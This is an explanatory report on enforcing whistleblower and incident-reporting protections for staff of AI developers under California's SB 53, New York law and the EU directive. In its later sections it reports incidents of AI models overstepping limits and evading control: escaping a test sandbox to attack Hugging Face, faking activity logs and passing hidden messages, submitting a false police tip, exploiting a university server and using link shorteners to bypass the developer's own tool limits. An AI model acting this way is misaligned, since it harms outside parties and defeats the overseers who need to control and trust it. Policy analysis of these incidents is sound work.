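# Enforcing whistleblower and incident-reporting protections for staff of AI developers

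## The protections, and what it takes to enforce them

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation by someone who knows of it through their work. The report may go to a manager, a regulator, a legislator or the press. Employers sometimes retaliate by dismissing, demoting, threatening or otherwise harming the worker because of the report, which many countries forbid. Since 2025, legislators in the United States have also written rules specifically for companies that develop the most capable AI models. These rules are meant to ensure that an engineer who reports a safety danger keeps her job or gets it back, but whether she can enforce them depends largely on procedure.

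Much of the difficulty in enforcing these protections lies in proving that an employer acted "because of" a worker's whistleblowing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Nobody outside the company can tell from those facts alone whether OpenAI retaliated.

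A ban on retaliation also doesn't require a company to act on a warning, since it governs only how the company treats the person who gave it. In 2024 a Microsoft software engineer told the Federal Trade Commission and the company's board that the image generator Copilot Designer was producing violent content alongside images of children. According to *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025), Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes.

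### The company's duty and the worker's right

Incident reporting is separate from whistleblower protection, though the same statute often covers both. Under SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of incident, three of which require that harm has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty when a company fails to report.

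A worker may report dangers, including those that have not yet hurt anyone, and her employer may not punish her for it. If the company does punish her, she can sue in her own name. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) also notes that whistleblowers have a private right of action, although there is none for the company's own failures.

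Enforcing the duty to report incidents relies on whistleblower protection. A company that hides an incident breaches SB 53, and the people most likely to know about the breach are on its staff. If one of its safety staff tells the Attorney General, the law protects that disclosure. Without such a report, the Attorney General may never learn of the breach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, makes separate recommendations on the two tools. It lists whistleblower protection among the ways to make companies more transparent, and treats adverse event reporting under its own heading, as a way to monitor harm after release.

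### Why warnings from AI staff matter

The demand for AI-specific protection goes back to an open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Thirteen people signed it, 11 of them current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The letter came a few weeks after news broke of OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing staff could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company.

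The signers argued that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Yet confidentiality agreements kept those employees from speaking to anyone except the companies themselves. The signers asked for four commitments:

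- no agreements that bar risk-related criticism, and no retaliation for it through a worker's earned financial benefits
- an anonymous route for concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
- a culture of open criticism, so long as trade secrets stay protected
- no retaliation against staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

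The four commitments are addressed to the companies, and none gives a worker a court to go to, a deadline for a ruling, or a remedy. Cortese and colleagues argue that such pledges are unenforceable without a legal requirement behind them.

The letter specifically objected that ordinary whistleblower protection centres on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signers involved no lawbreaking. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives an example. A company's routine evaluation finds that its new model, with a little coaxing, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to match its competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, and publicly misdescribes the test results. An employee reports the real results in confidence to a government agency, and the company fires her. Bullock and Arnold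 doubted that she would have any legal recourse, because it was so unclear whether the company had done anything unlawful.

SB 53 has improved her position since mid-2025, though it is still not secure. The law forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the misdescribed results might now be a violation that she could safely report. But its definition of catastrophic risk covers property damage only above $1 billion, and the damage in the example is tens of millions of dollars.

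A real case shares some of these features. Sayidali and colleagues recount how an OpenAI model, during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They find it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had seen this coming and told a government body beforehand, when she could have pointed only to a danger.

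Bullock and Arnold note that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. This is good evidence that insiders have useful information even in a closely regulated industry. It is weaker evidence that protection alone would lead them to report it, because the commission pays for tips, while the AI laws so far mostly offer protection without a reward. Bullock and Arnold also accept that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee give a company's technical secrets to a competitor, which is one reason legislators usually limit who may receive a protected report.

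### The laws in outline

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in any industry who have "reasonable cause to believe" that they are reporting a breach of law, as quoted in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021). SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, also protects certain safety staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk, whether or not it involves a breach of law. Congress has legislated sector by sector, in areas such as railways, nuclear energy and securities. The Labor Department agency OSHA administers more than 20 of these laws, but none is dedicated to the tech industry, according to the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*. The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law, and Article 87 of the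 AI Act, the EU's main AI statute, applies the directive to breaches of that act. This protection applies from 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The U.S. Senate's pending *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect AI workers across the United States who report violations of federal law, security lapses or substantial dangers.

Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered protections nearly identical to those in the whistleblower bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. In late September, Grassley sought to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Illinois has already enacted a law that combines incident reporting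 with whistleblower protection. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The European directive works through each country's own legislation. The European Commission found in 2024 that several national laws fell short in the subjects they covered and in their measures against retaliation, according to Koivula and Koch's guide for potential whistleblowers. Two people who report the same breach from different member states may therefore not get the same protection.

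### The chain of enforcement

A protection is enforceable only if a worker whose employer has punished her can get through every stage of a case. She must have made a report that the law protects. An agency or court must still be open to her, and it must decide in reasonable time. Relief must arrive before she gives up, and the consequences for the employer must be serious enough to matter.

A report can fall outside the law because of who made it, what it contained or who received it. SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. A safety researcher who takes a well-founded warning straight to a newspaper cannot rely on SB 53 for that disclosure, even if her employer clearly fired her for it.

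A law can prohibit retaliation without giving workers a forum in which to seek relief. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises congressional offices on whistleblower laws, gives the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act as an example. Where a forum does exist, a worker can lose access to it if she files too late or has signed a contract that sends her claims to a private arbitrator.

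A slow forum can be nearly as bad for a worker as no forum. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards* calls for an administrative hearing or remedy, with the option of a jury trial in federal court if relief does not come in time. Workers must also be able to prove their case with evidence they can realistically obtain, and the employer holds most of the documents about a dismissal.

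Meanwhile she has no salary and the company can usually afford to wait, so she may settle for little or take another job and drop the case. The Ombuds' standards therefore include interim relief, a temporary order that pauses the punishment once a preliminary finding favors the worker. SB 53 lets the safety staff it covers ask a court for a temporary order.

Losing a retaliation case may cost a company little. If a court orders it to take an engineer back and pay her the year's wages she missed, she may be made whole, but the company has paid only what it would have paid her anyway, plus lawyers' fees. Meanwhile, her colleagues have spent a year seeing what happens to people who report. SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation does not cover retaliation. It applies when a large developer fails to publish the required documents, makes false statements, fails to report an incident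 or departs from its own safety framework.

If a case must pass five stages and, to use an invented figure, four in five cases pass each one, about 33 per cent (0.8⁵) reach the end. Perfecting one stage raises that only to 41 per cent. A legislature that writes a generous rule of proof but keeps a 30-day filing deadline may therefore have improved very little. A worker deciding whether to speak also has to consider all five stages.

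Laws and press attention can change behavior without a court case, which is a fair objection to so strict a test. Bullock and Arnold expect a ban on retaliation to encourage reports partly by sending a social signal that governments value them, and OpenAI gave up its exit terms under press attention, with no judgment against it. But the signal depends on people believing that somebody could enforce the rule, and press attention tends to go to famous cases. An unknown engineer with a technical complaint probably needs a law that can be enforced.

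### Deadlines, presumptions and interim orders

Enforcement involves several time limits that are easy to confuse. A filing deadline is the period in which a worker must file her claim or lose it. Under the laws that OSHA enforces, it ranges from 30 to 180 days. OSHA's *How to File a Whistleblower Complaint* explains that the count begins when the employer takes the action, such as a firing, and tells the employee. A presumption window is a set period after the worker's report. If the employer punishes her within that period, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. An interim order is a temporary order from a court or agency, for instance to keep paying a salary, that lasts until the case is decided or until a date the court sets.

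Suppose a law has a 90-day presumption window and a 30-day filing deadline, and a researcher reports a danger on 1 March and loses her job on 10 May. The presumption window runs from the report to 30 May, so it covers the dismissal, and the employer has to explain why it dismissed her. The filing deadline runs from the dismissal, so she has until 9 June to file her claim. With a 180-day deadline, she would have until 6 November.

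Now suppose the employer waits until 15 June to dismiss her. The presumption has expired, so she must prove the link between report and dismissal without it. Her time to file starts only at the dismissal, so she has until 15 July. An employer can therefore avoid the presumption by delaying the punishment, but the worker will miss the filing deadline only if she herself delays.

The consequences also differ. Once the window has passed, she can still pursue her case, but it is harder. If she misses the filing deadline, she has no case under that law, however strong her evidence. If an interim order lapses, her claim continues but her pay stops, and she has to decide how long she can carry on without it.

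## Which staff and which warnings the law protects

Whether the law protects a worker's warning depends on whether it covers her and whether it covers what she is warning about. In California, the first largely determines how strict the test for the second is. If a safety researcher and a salesperson at the same company send the same email about a danger and the company fires them both for it, SB 53 may protect only the researcher.

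Section 1102.5 already lets any employee in California report a suspected breach of law. SB 53 keeps that right and in practice expands it by giving AI companies new legal duties. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can now report a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, a failure to report a critical safety incident, a missing transparency report, or a company's departure from its own published safety framework.

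SB 53 adds a second tier of protection for "covered employees", meaning staff whose job is to assess, manage or otherwise deal with the risk of a critical safety incident. They may also report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law.

The line between the tiers has moved since the bill's early days. The experts who advised Governor Newsom in 2025 wanted legislators to consider protecting more than reports of lawbreaking. Their example, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), was a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. For the largest developers, that is now a breach of SB 53, so any employee can report it. But this right depends on what the company chose to promise. If a company commits in its framework to testing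 dangerous models on machines with no internet connection, an employee who sees one tested on a connected machine can report a breach. A breach is much harder to show if the company promised only "appropriate safeguards".

### Which employers SB 53 covers

The second tier applies only at a "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The ban on retaliation applies to all frontier developers, but only large ones must publish and follow a safety framework.

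On 26 January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. That count is now out of date. It was probably too low even then, because Anthropic had already published an SB 53 compliance framework in December 2025 in which it treated itself as covered by the law.

Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The estimate is plausible, but the paper also states that no existing model reaches the computing threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 passed it in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Several of those will come from the same developer, so the projection doesn't show how many companies the law would cover.

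On this evidence, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are frontier developers, and Google DeepMind very probably is. Google's revenue is far above the $500 million threshold. Meta and Microsoft are likely frontier developers too, but this is less certain because companies seldom publish how much computing power they used.

The range of companies the law covers may also change. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the design questions California still faces in carrying out the law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies meet them. Definitions that outsiders can verify would help employees at mid-sized laboratories, who may now be unable to tell whether their employer is a frontier developer.

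Once a company qualifies, a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk from its smaller general-purpose systems as well as from its biggest models, because the whistleblower chapter refers to "foundation models", a class with no computing threshold.

### Who is a "covered employee"

The definition clearly covers someone who runs tests for dangerous capabilities, because that person is responsible for assessing the relevant risks. It is much less clear whether it covers an engineer who maintains the company's servers.

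The Institute for Law & AI sets out a broad reading that would cover the server engineer. For whistleblowing purposes, a critical safety incident includes the theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, if the theft causes a loss of property. Anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing such a theft. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only those members who deal with catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide between the two readings.

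The drafting of SB 53 gives the broad reading some support. The law defines critical safety incidents twice, once for the company's duty to report and once for whistleblowers, and only the whistleblower definition includes a theft of model weights that causes nothing beyond property loss. Still, an engineer who relies on the broad reading could lose her job without legal protection if a court interprets the law more narrowly.

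A frontier developer must notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year and getting an acknowledgement. If the company sent her the annual notice, that could help her, because the company would find it awkward to argue later that she was never covered. A notice posted at work proves very little about whether she was covered.

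### How contractors dropped out

Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. The San Francisco Public Press traced the removal of these other groups to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, in the last weeks before the bill passed, but could not establish who had asked for them. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he did not recall the details. However, a co-sponsor said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm leaks could do to their businesses.

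Before the final vote on SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill does not protect third parties such as auditors and red-teamers. Red-teamers attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, and AI companies often hire them from outside. SB 53 therefore leaves out many of the people whose job is to discover what a model can do.

Section 1102.5 doesn't fill the gap, because it also protects only employees. A contractor's best option in California is to argue that she was really an employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could work for someone with a long-term, full-time contract at one company. California's Labor Code generally presumes that a paid worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves that she works free of its control, outside its usual business and in an independent trade of her own. A company that builds AI models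 would struggle to show that testing them is outside its usual business.

But the Labor Code has many exceptions to that presumption, and she would have to win that argument before a court considered her warning. A red-teamer on an outside testing firm's payroll is in a weaker position, because her employer is that firm, not the developer.

### What she must believe

Both California tiers use the standard of "reasonable cause to believe". The worker needs facts that would lead a reasonable person in her position to the same conclusion, such as test logs or a manager's written instruction to skip a check. A sincere hunch is not enough, but her conclusion doesn't have to be correct.

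SB 53 sets a lower standard for using the anonymous reporting channel that large developers must provide, requiring only that a covered employee have a good-faith belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee can use the channel properly, on good faith alone, and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes her.

### Which dangers count as catastrophic

For a warning about a danger that breaks no law, she must have reasonable cause to believe in a "catastrophic risk". The harm must be large enough: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. It must arise from a single incident. And that incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

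- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The size test applies to the harm that would follow if the danger came about, not to the average harm over all outcomes. Suppose a researcher estimates a 2 per cent chance that a model will escape control and kill 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is only 20 (0.02 × 1,000), but the risk can still qualify if a 2 per cent chance makes it "material", which SB 53 does not define. A near-certain injury to 40 people cannot qualify, because too few people would be harmed.

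Few people could confidently make such an estimate about a new kind of system. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the threshold arbitrary and expects employers to litigate each qualifying phrase. The law requires reasonable cause to believe in a risk, not proof of damage, so Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy overstated the test when she told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk would cause. But an employee must decide whether to speak before she knows how a judge will view her estimate, and a cautious one may well keep quiet.

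The single-incident rule excludes harm that accumulates. The Institute for Law & AI notes that if a model threatened hundreds of lives through separate events at different times, the danger might never count as catastrophic. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the labor-law site OnLabor, gives the example, close to events that have already occurred, of an employee who discloses that a chatbot creates emotional attachments and contributes to psychotic episodes. Each user's crisis is a separate event, and none of the three listed kinds of conduct fits.

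What the list covers also depends on who is in control. A cyberattack that a model carries out alone can count, but one that a person directs does not, however much damage it does. In Bullock and Arnold's example, a user coaxes a model into a cyberattack, so the employee's warning could go unprotected for this reason as well as because of the amount of damage.

SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from the model's combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as property damage. Luskin objects to the federal exclusion, citing nuclear tests in Nevada that were lawful but badly harmed people's health.

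SB 53 protects covered employees who warn of a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs. Some critics have read the law as protecting staff only after someone has been hurt, and the San Francisco Public Press, comparing it with laws for other industries, marked it as giving no protection before harm occurs. This reading confuses "catastrophic risk" with "critical safety incident". Most kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but that definition determines who is a covered employee and what the company must report.

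The law does leave a smaller gap. If a model escaped control and killed one person, the company would have to report a critical safety incident. But a safety researcher who warned of this beforehand would have no protection under the danger rule, because one death is too few. To be protected, she would need to find a breach of law to report.

### New York and the European Union

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no computing threshold or minimum number of victims, and it doesn't limit protection to particular technologies. The Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. Gantt's chatbot warning would have a good chance of protection, since he thinks it would meet almost identical wording in the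 pending federal bill.

The section also treats an individual independent contractor as an employee, unless she is an employer herself. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, relies on this existing protection, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The main limit is the phrase "public health or safety". A danger that threatens only money or confidential data may not count, and the worker would then need a breach of law to be protected.

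The Illinois law's whistleblower protections take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the first parts of the act, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

Of these laws, the EU directive protects the widest range of people. It covers those who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, former staff, job applicants and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also covers the reporting person's colleagues and relatives if they could suffer retaliation at work because of the report. SB 53 has no equivalent protection for relatives. The Institute for Law & AI considers this gap a strong deterrent to reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI.

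The directive covers a narrower range of subjects than New York's law, because a report must concern a breach of EU law. The report can also concern a reasonable suspicion that a breach is very likely to happen, or conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without strictly violating it. The directive now covers breaches of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and keep them secure. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A worker who reports that her company is ignoring a grave danger will therefore often be reporting a breach as well.

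An employee's position is weaker before a model is released. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Its duties on systemic risk make most sense if companies begin to meet them before then, so she can argue that a danger in an unreleased model amounts to a breach, but she can't be sure that it does.

### One warning from three workers

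Suppose a large frontier developer is testing a new model's hacking skills in an environment that is meant to be sealed. Someone notices that it still has a route to the internet. She warns a legally recognised recipient that the model could get out and break into other organisations' systems. Nothing has happened yet when the company dismisses her or ends her contract.

The scenario is realistic. Singer and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three events in October 2026 in which AI agents, during an outside firm's alignment evaluation, probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data. Someone who had predicted these events would have been right about the behaviour, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

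| Who gives the warning | California: danger (SB 53) | California: breach of law | New York: section 740 | EU directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Protected if she reasonably fears harm above the threshold | Protected if she reasonably believes there is a breach | Protected if she reasonably fears for public health or safety, or reports a breach | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach, with doubt before release |
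| Sales engineer | Not protected | As for the researcher | As for the researcher | As for the researcher |
| Contracted red-teamer | Not protected, unless a court finds she is a covered employee | Not protected, unless a court finds she is an employee | As for the researcher, if she contracts as an individual | As for the researcher |

The safety researcher easily meets the test for the kind of danger, because a model that breaks out is evading its developer's control. The test for the size of the harm is harder to meet. If the open route leads to systems that run hospitals or a power grid, she can reasonably fear more than 50 serious injuries. If it leads to a software company's customer records, she would need grounds to fear $1 billion in property damage, and she probably doesn't have them. It would help her to describe in her warning which systems the model could reach and what might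 happen there.

She can also use the breach route. A large developer must describe in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the company promises isolated testing in that framework, the open connection breaks the promise, and she doesn't need to estimate casualties.

The sales engineer, who helps customers install the model, can be protected only for reporting a breach. In California, she is unprotected if she warns only that the test looks dangerous, but she can be protected if she reports that it departs from a named commitment in the framework, which she can read on the company's website. She may still lack reasonable cause for that report if her only evidence is a remark overheard at lunch.

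If the breach route fails, she might still sue under the common law for a dismissal that violates public policy. Luskin thinks California employees have significant rights of this kind. Gantt agrees such a claim could succeed, but argues that people need to know beforehand that they won't lose their jobs.

The red-teamer is the most likely of the three to find the open route, since looking for one is her job. She probably has no protection in California. In New York she has the same protection as the researcher if she works for the developer under her own contract. In the EU she is covered even if she works for a testing firm, though it is uncertain, for her as for everyone else, whether the law covers warnings about an unreleased model.

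### The case for a narrow law

Restricting danger reports to safety staff should make the reports better informed. The Institute for Law & AI accepts this as an advantage, because the people who manage these risks are usually best placed to judge them. A salesperson who misreads a test result could start an investigation that takes the safety team away from its work.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had access to the whistleblower protections, the number who might use them unfairly against companies would go "really high". He described the final text as an attempt to balance public protection with the laboratories' concern for their trade secrets.

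The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the "specific and substantial danger" standard. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, they argued that existing law ties protection to illegal acts so that everyone knows what it covers. They also argued that researchers who try new things often disagree about what is risky, and that the standard can be read in different ways.

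The "reasonable cause" standard for belief already screens out most uninformed reports, so the argument about informed reports, though reasonable, adds little support for excluding staff by job title. A salesperson with no evidence fails the test whether or not she is a covered employee. Excluding her matters only when she has good evidence, and a government would want those reports. The argument also doesn't justify leaving out red-teamers, who may know more about a model's dangers than most of the developer's permanent staff.

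A legislature can keep trade secrets in reports away from competitors by controlling who receives the reports, without denying protection to the person who found the danger. SB 53 already limits who may receive a protected report and exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. The Attorney General must also strongly consider trade-secret risks before passing such a report on. Protecting a broader class of whistleblowers would still lead to some leaks, because more people would handle sensitive information.

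Experience in other industries also favors a broader law. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and cover safety hazards even when no one has broken a law. Legislators have therefore accepted the broader scope in industries that also have valuable secrets. The comparison doesn't measure how often people abuse those laws, so it can't rule out Gandhi's worry.

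The trade groups' point about clarity is the hardest to answer, because a breach of law is easier to identify than a danger. However, they weaken it in their own letter by citing, as an existing safeguard, federal laws that protect reports of "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety". SB 53's narrow version is hardly clearer. An employee in New York has to judge whether a danger is substantial and specific, while a researcher in California must make nearly the same judgment and then estimate whether there would be more than 50 victims.

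## Reporting an incident or a danger, and who acts on it

A worker whose warning qualifies for protection still has to give it to a recipient the law recognises. Her employer's duty to report incidents can't replace her warning because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, it doesn't cover dangers that haven't yet led to an incident. If the state hears of such a danger in time, it will probably be from an employee. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch think the law therefore places a moral responsibility on staff that is far greater than the legal responsibility it places on companies.

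### What companies must report

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm: a breach or theft of a frontier model's weights that kills or injures someone, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth kind, which doesn't require harm, is a model's deception of its developer. In AGORA's copy of the statute, this counts only if the model subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception.

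A developer must send a report within 15 days to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, want governments to find out much more, such as how the company detected the incident, how long it took to stop it, and whether there were earlier signs.

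A police force or public safety agency can receive the 24-hour notice of an imminent danger. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

### Why the Hugging Face breach needed no report

The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of these definitions. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told state legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

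The incident plainly doesn't fit the categories that require harm, because there were no known injuries and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause is harder to rule out. Its exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to bring out the deception itself, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes too far when it describes SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

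Arnold and Llerena also think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. In July they were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because no public account showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August the research group METR reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue.

The remaining question is whether the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because an intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of a mass-casualty event. But about 700 agents joined an attack on an outside company after escaping their test environment, and SB 53's list of catastrophic conduct includes both autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control. Snow's answer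 is an agency's reading of the law, not a court's, and he gave it before METR published its findings.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the test is circular, because nobody can tell whether an incident involved deception or pointed to a greater risk without the details a report is supposed to supply. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way, so their laws have the same problem.

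An earlier report might have been useful. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test had reached the open internet. The models had done so by 26 May. If SB 53 had counted an escape from a test environment as an incident in itself, and OpenAI had discovered the escape on 26 May, its report would have been due by 10 June, about a month before the attack.

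### Anthropic's October disclosures

Smaller incidents are even further from meeting the definitions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal work. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

The best-known case is a false tip about a murder. On 18 July, in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, the model filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved killings. It wrote as though the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect. The model's instructions ruled out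 logging in but not submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

Other models submitted government forms. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* cites a State Department official who said a test model had submitted 20 visa applications, 19 of them in August. Based on the published facts, SB 53 almost certainly didn't require anyone to report any of these cases.

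| What Claude did | Why SB 53 required no report |
|---|---|
| Sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | It caused no injury, and any deception was aimed at the police, not at Anthropic |
| Submitted visa applications | The State Department processed none of them |
| Used a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it | There was no known injury or large-scale damage |
| Used access tokens to reach public data that normally costs a fee | Any loss was far below $1 billion |
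| Used link-shortening services to get round limits on Anthropic's own web tool | This bypassed a developer's control, but with no sign of deception or of greater catastrophic risk |

The link-shortening case comes closest to meeting the deception clause, because the limits bypassed in it were the developer's own safeguards. The police tip might fall outside the reporting duty for another reason. The duty covers only frontier models, and Haiku 4.5 may have been trained with too little computing power to count as one. SB 53 encourages companies to report incidents involving other models but does not require it.

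The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. They learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and alerted the police on 7 October. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it.

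SB 53 would not have shortened the 72 days. Its reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so even if the tip had described a critical safety incident, Anthropic would have had until 13 October to report it. The law sets no deadline for discovering an incident. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it identifies critical safety incidents, and it must carry out any monitoring it promises there. But a company that promises little and monitors badly can take months to discover an incident without missing a deadline.

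It is less clear that the law should require a report of every such event. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Handling a report about a tip that was caught by a spam filter would be a poor use of an emergency agency's time. The university server incident is a better candidate for mandatory reporting, because a model found and used a security flaw in an outsider's system without being told to. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report less urgent events periodically, perhaps in anonymised and aggregated form. Regulators could then see patterns without needing a separate filing for each event.

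OpenAI now wants a broader law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording fits the Hugging Face breach well. It might not cover the university server, which was running a public analysis tool, and it would not cover the police tip.

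After Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that notifying the government and fixing security incidents was "not optional". UA.News notes that the report of this demand did not specify penalties or a way to check compliance. The demand may add little protection for employees, because Section 1102.5 protects reports that a company has broken a statute, rule or regulation, and a statement to the press is probably none of these.

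### When a missed report becomes a breach of law

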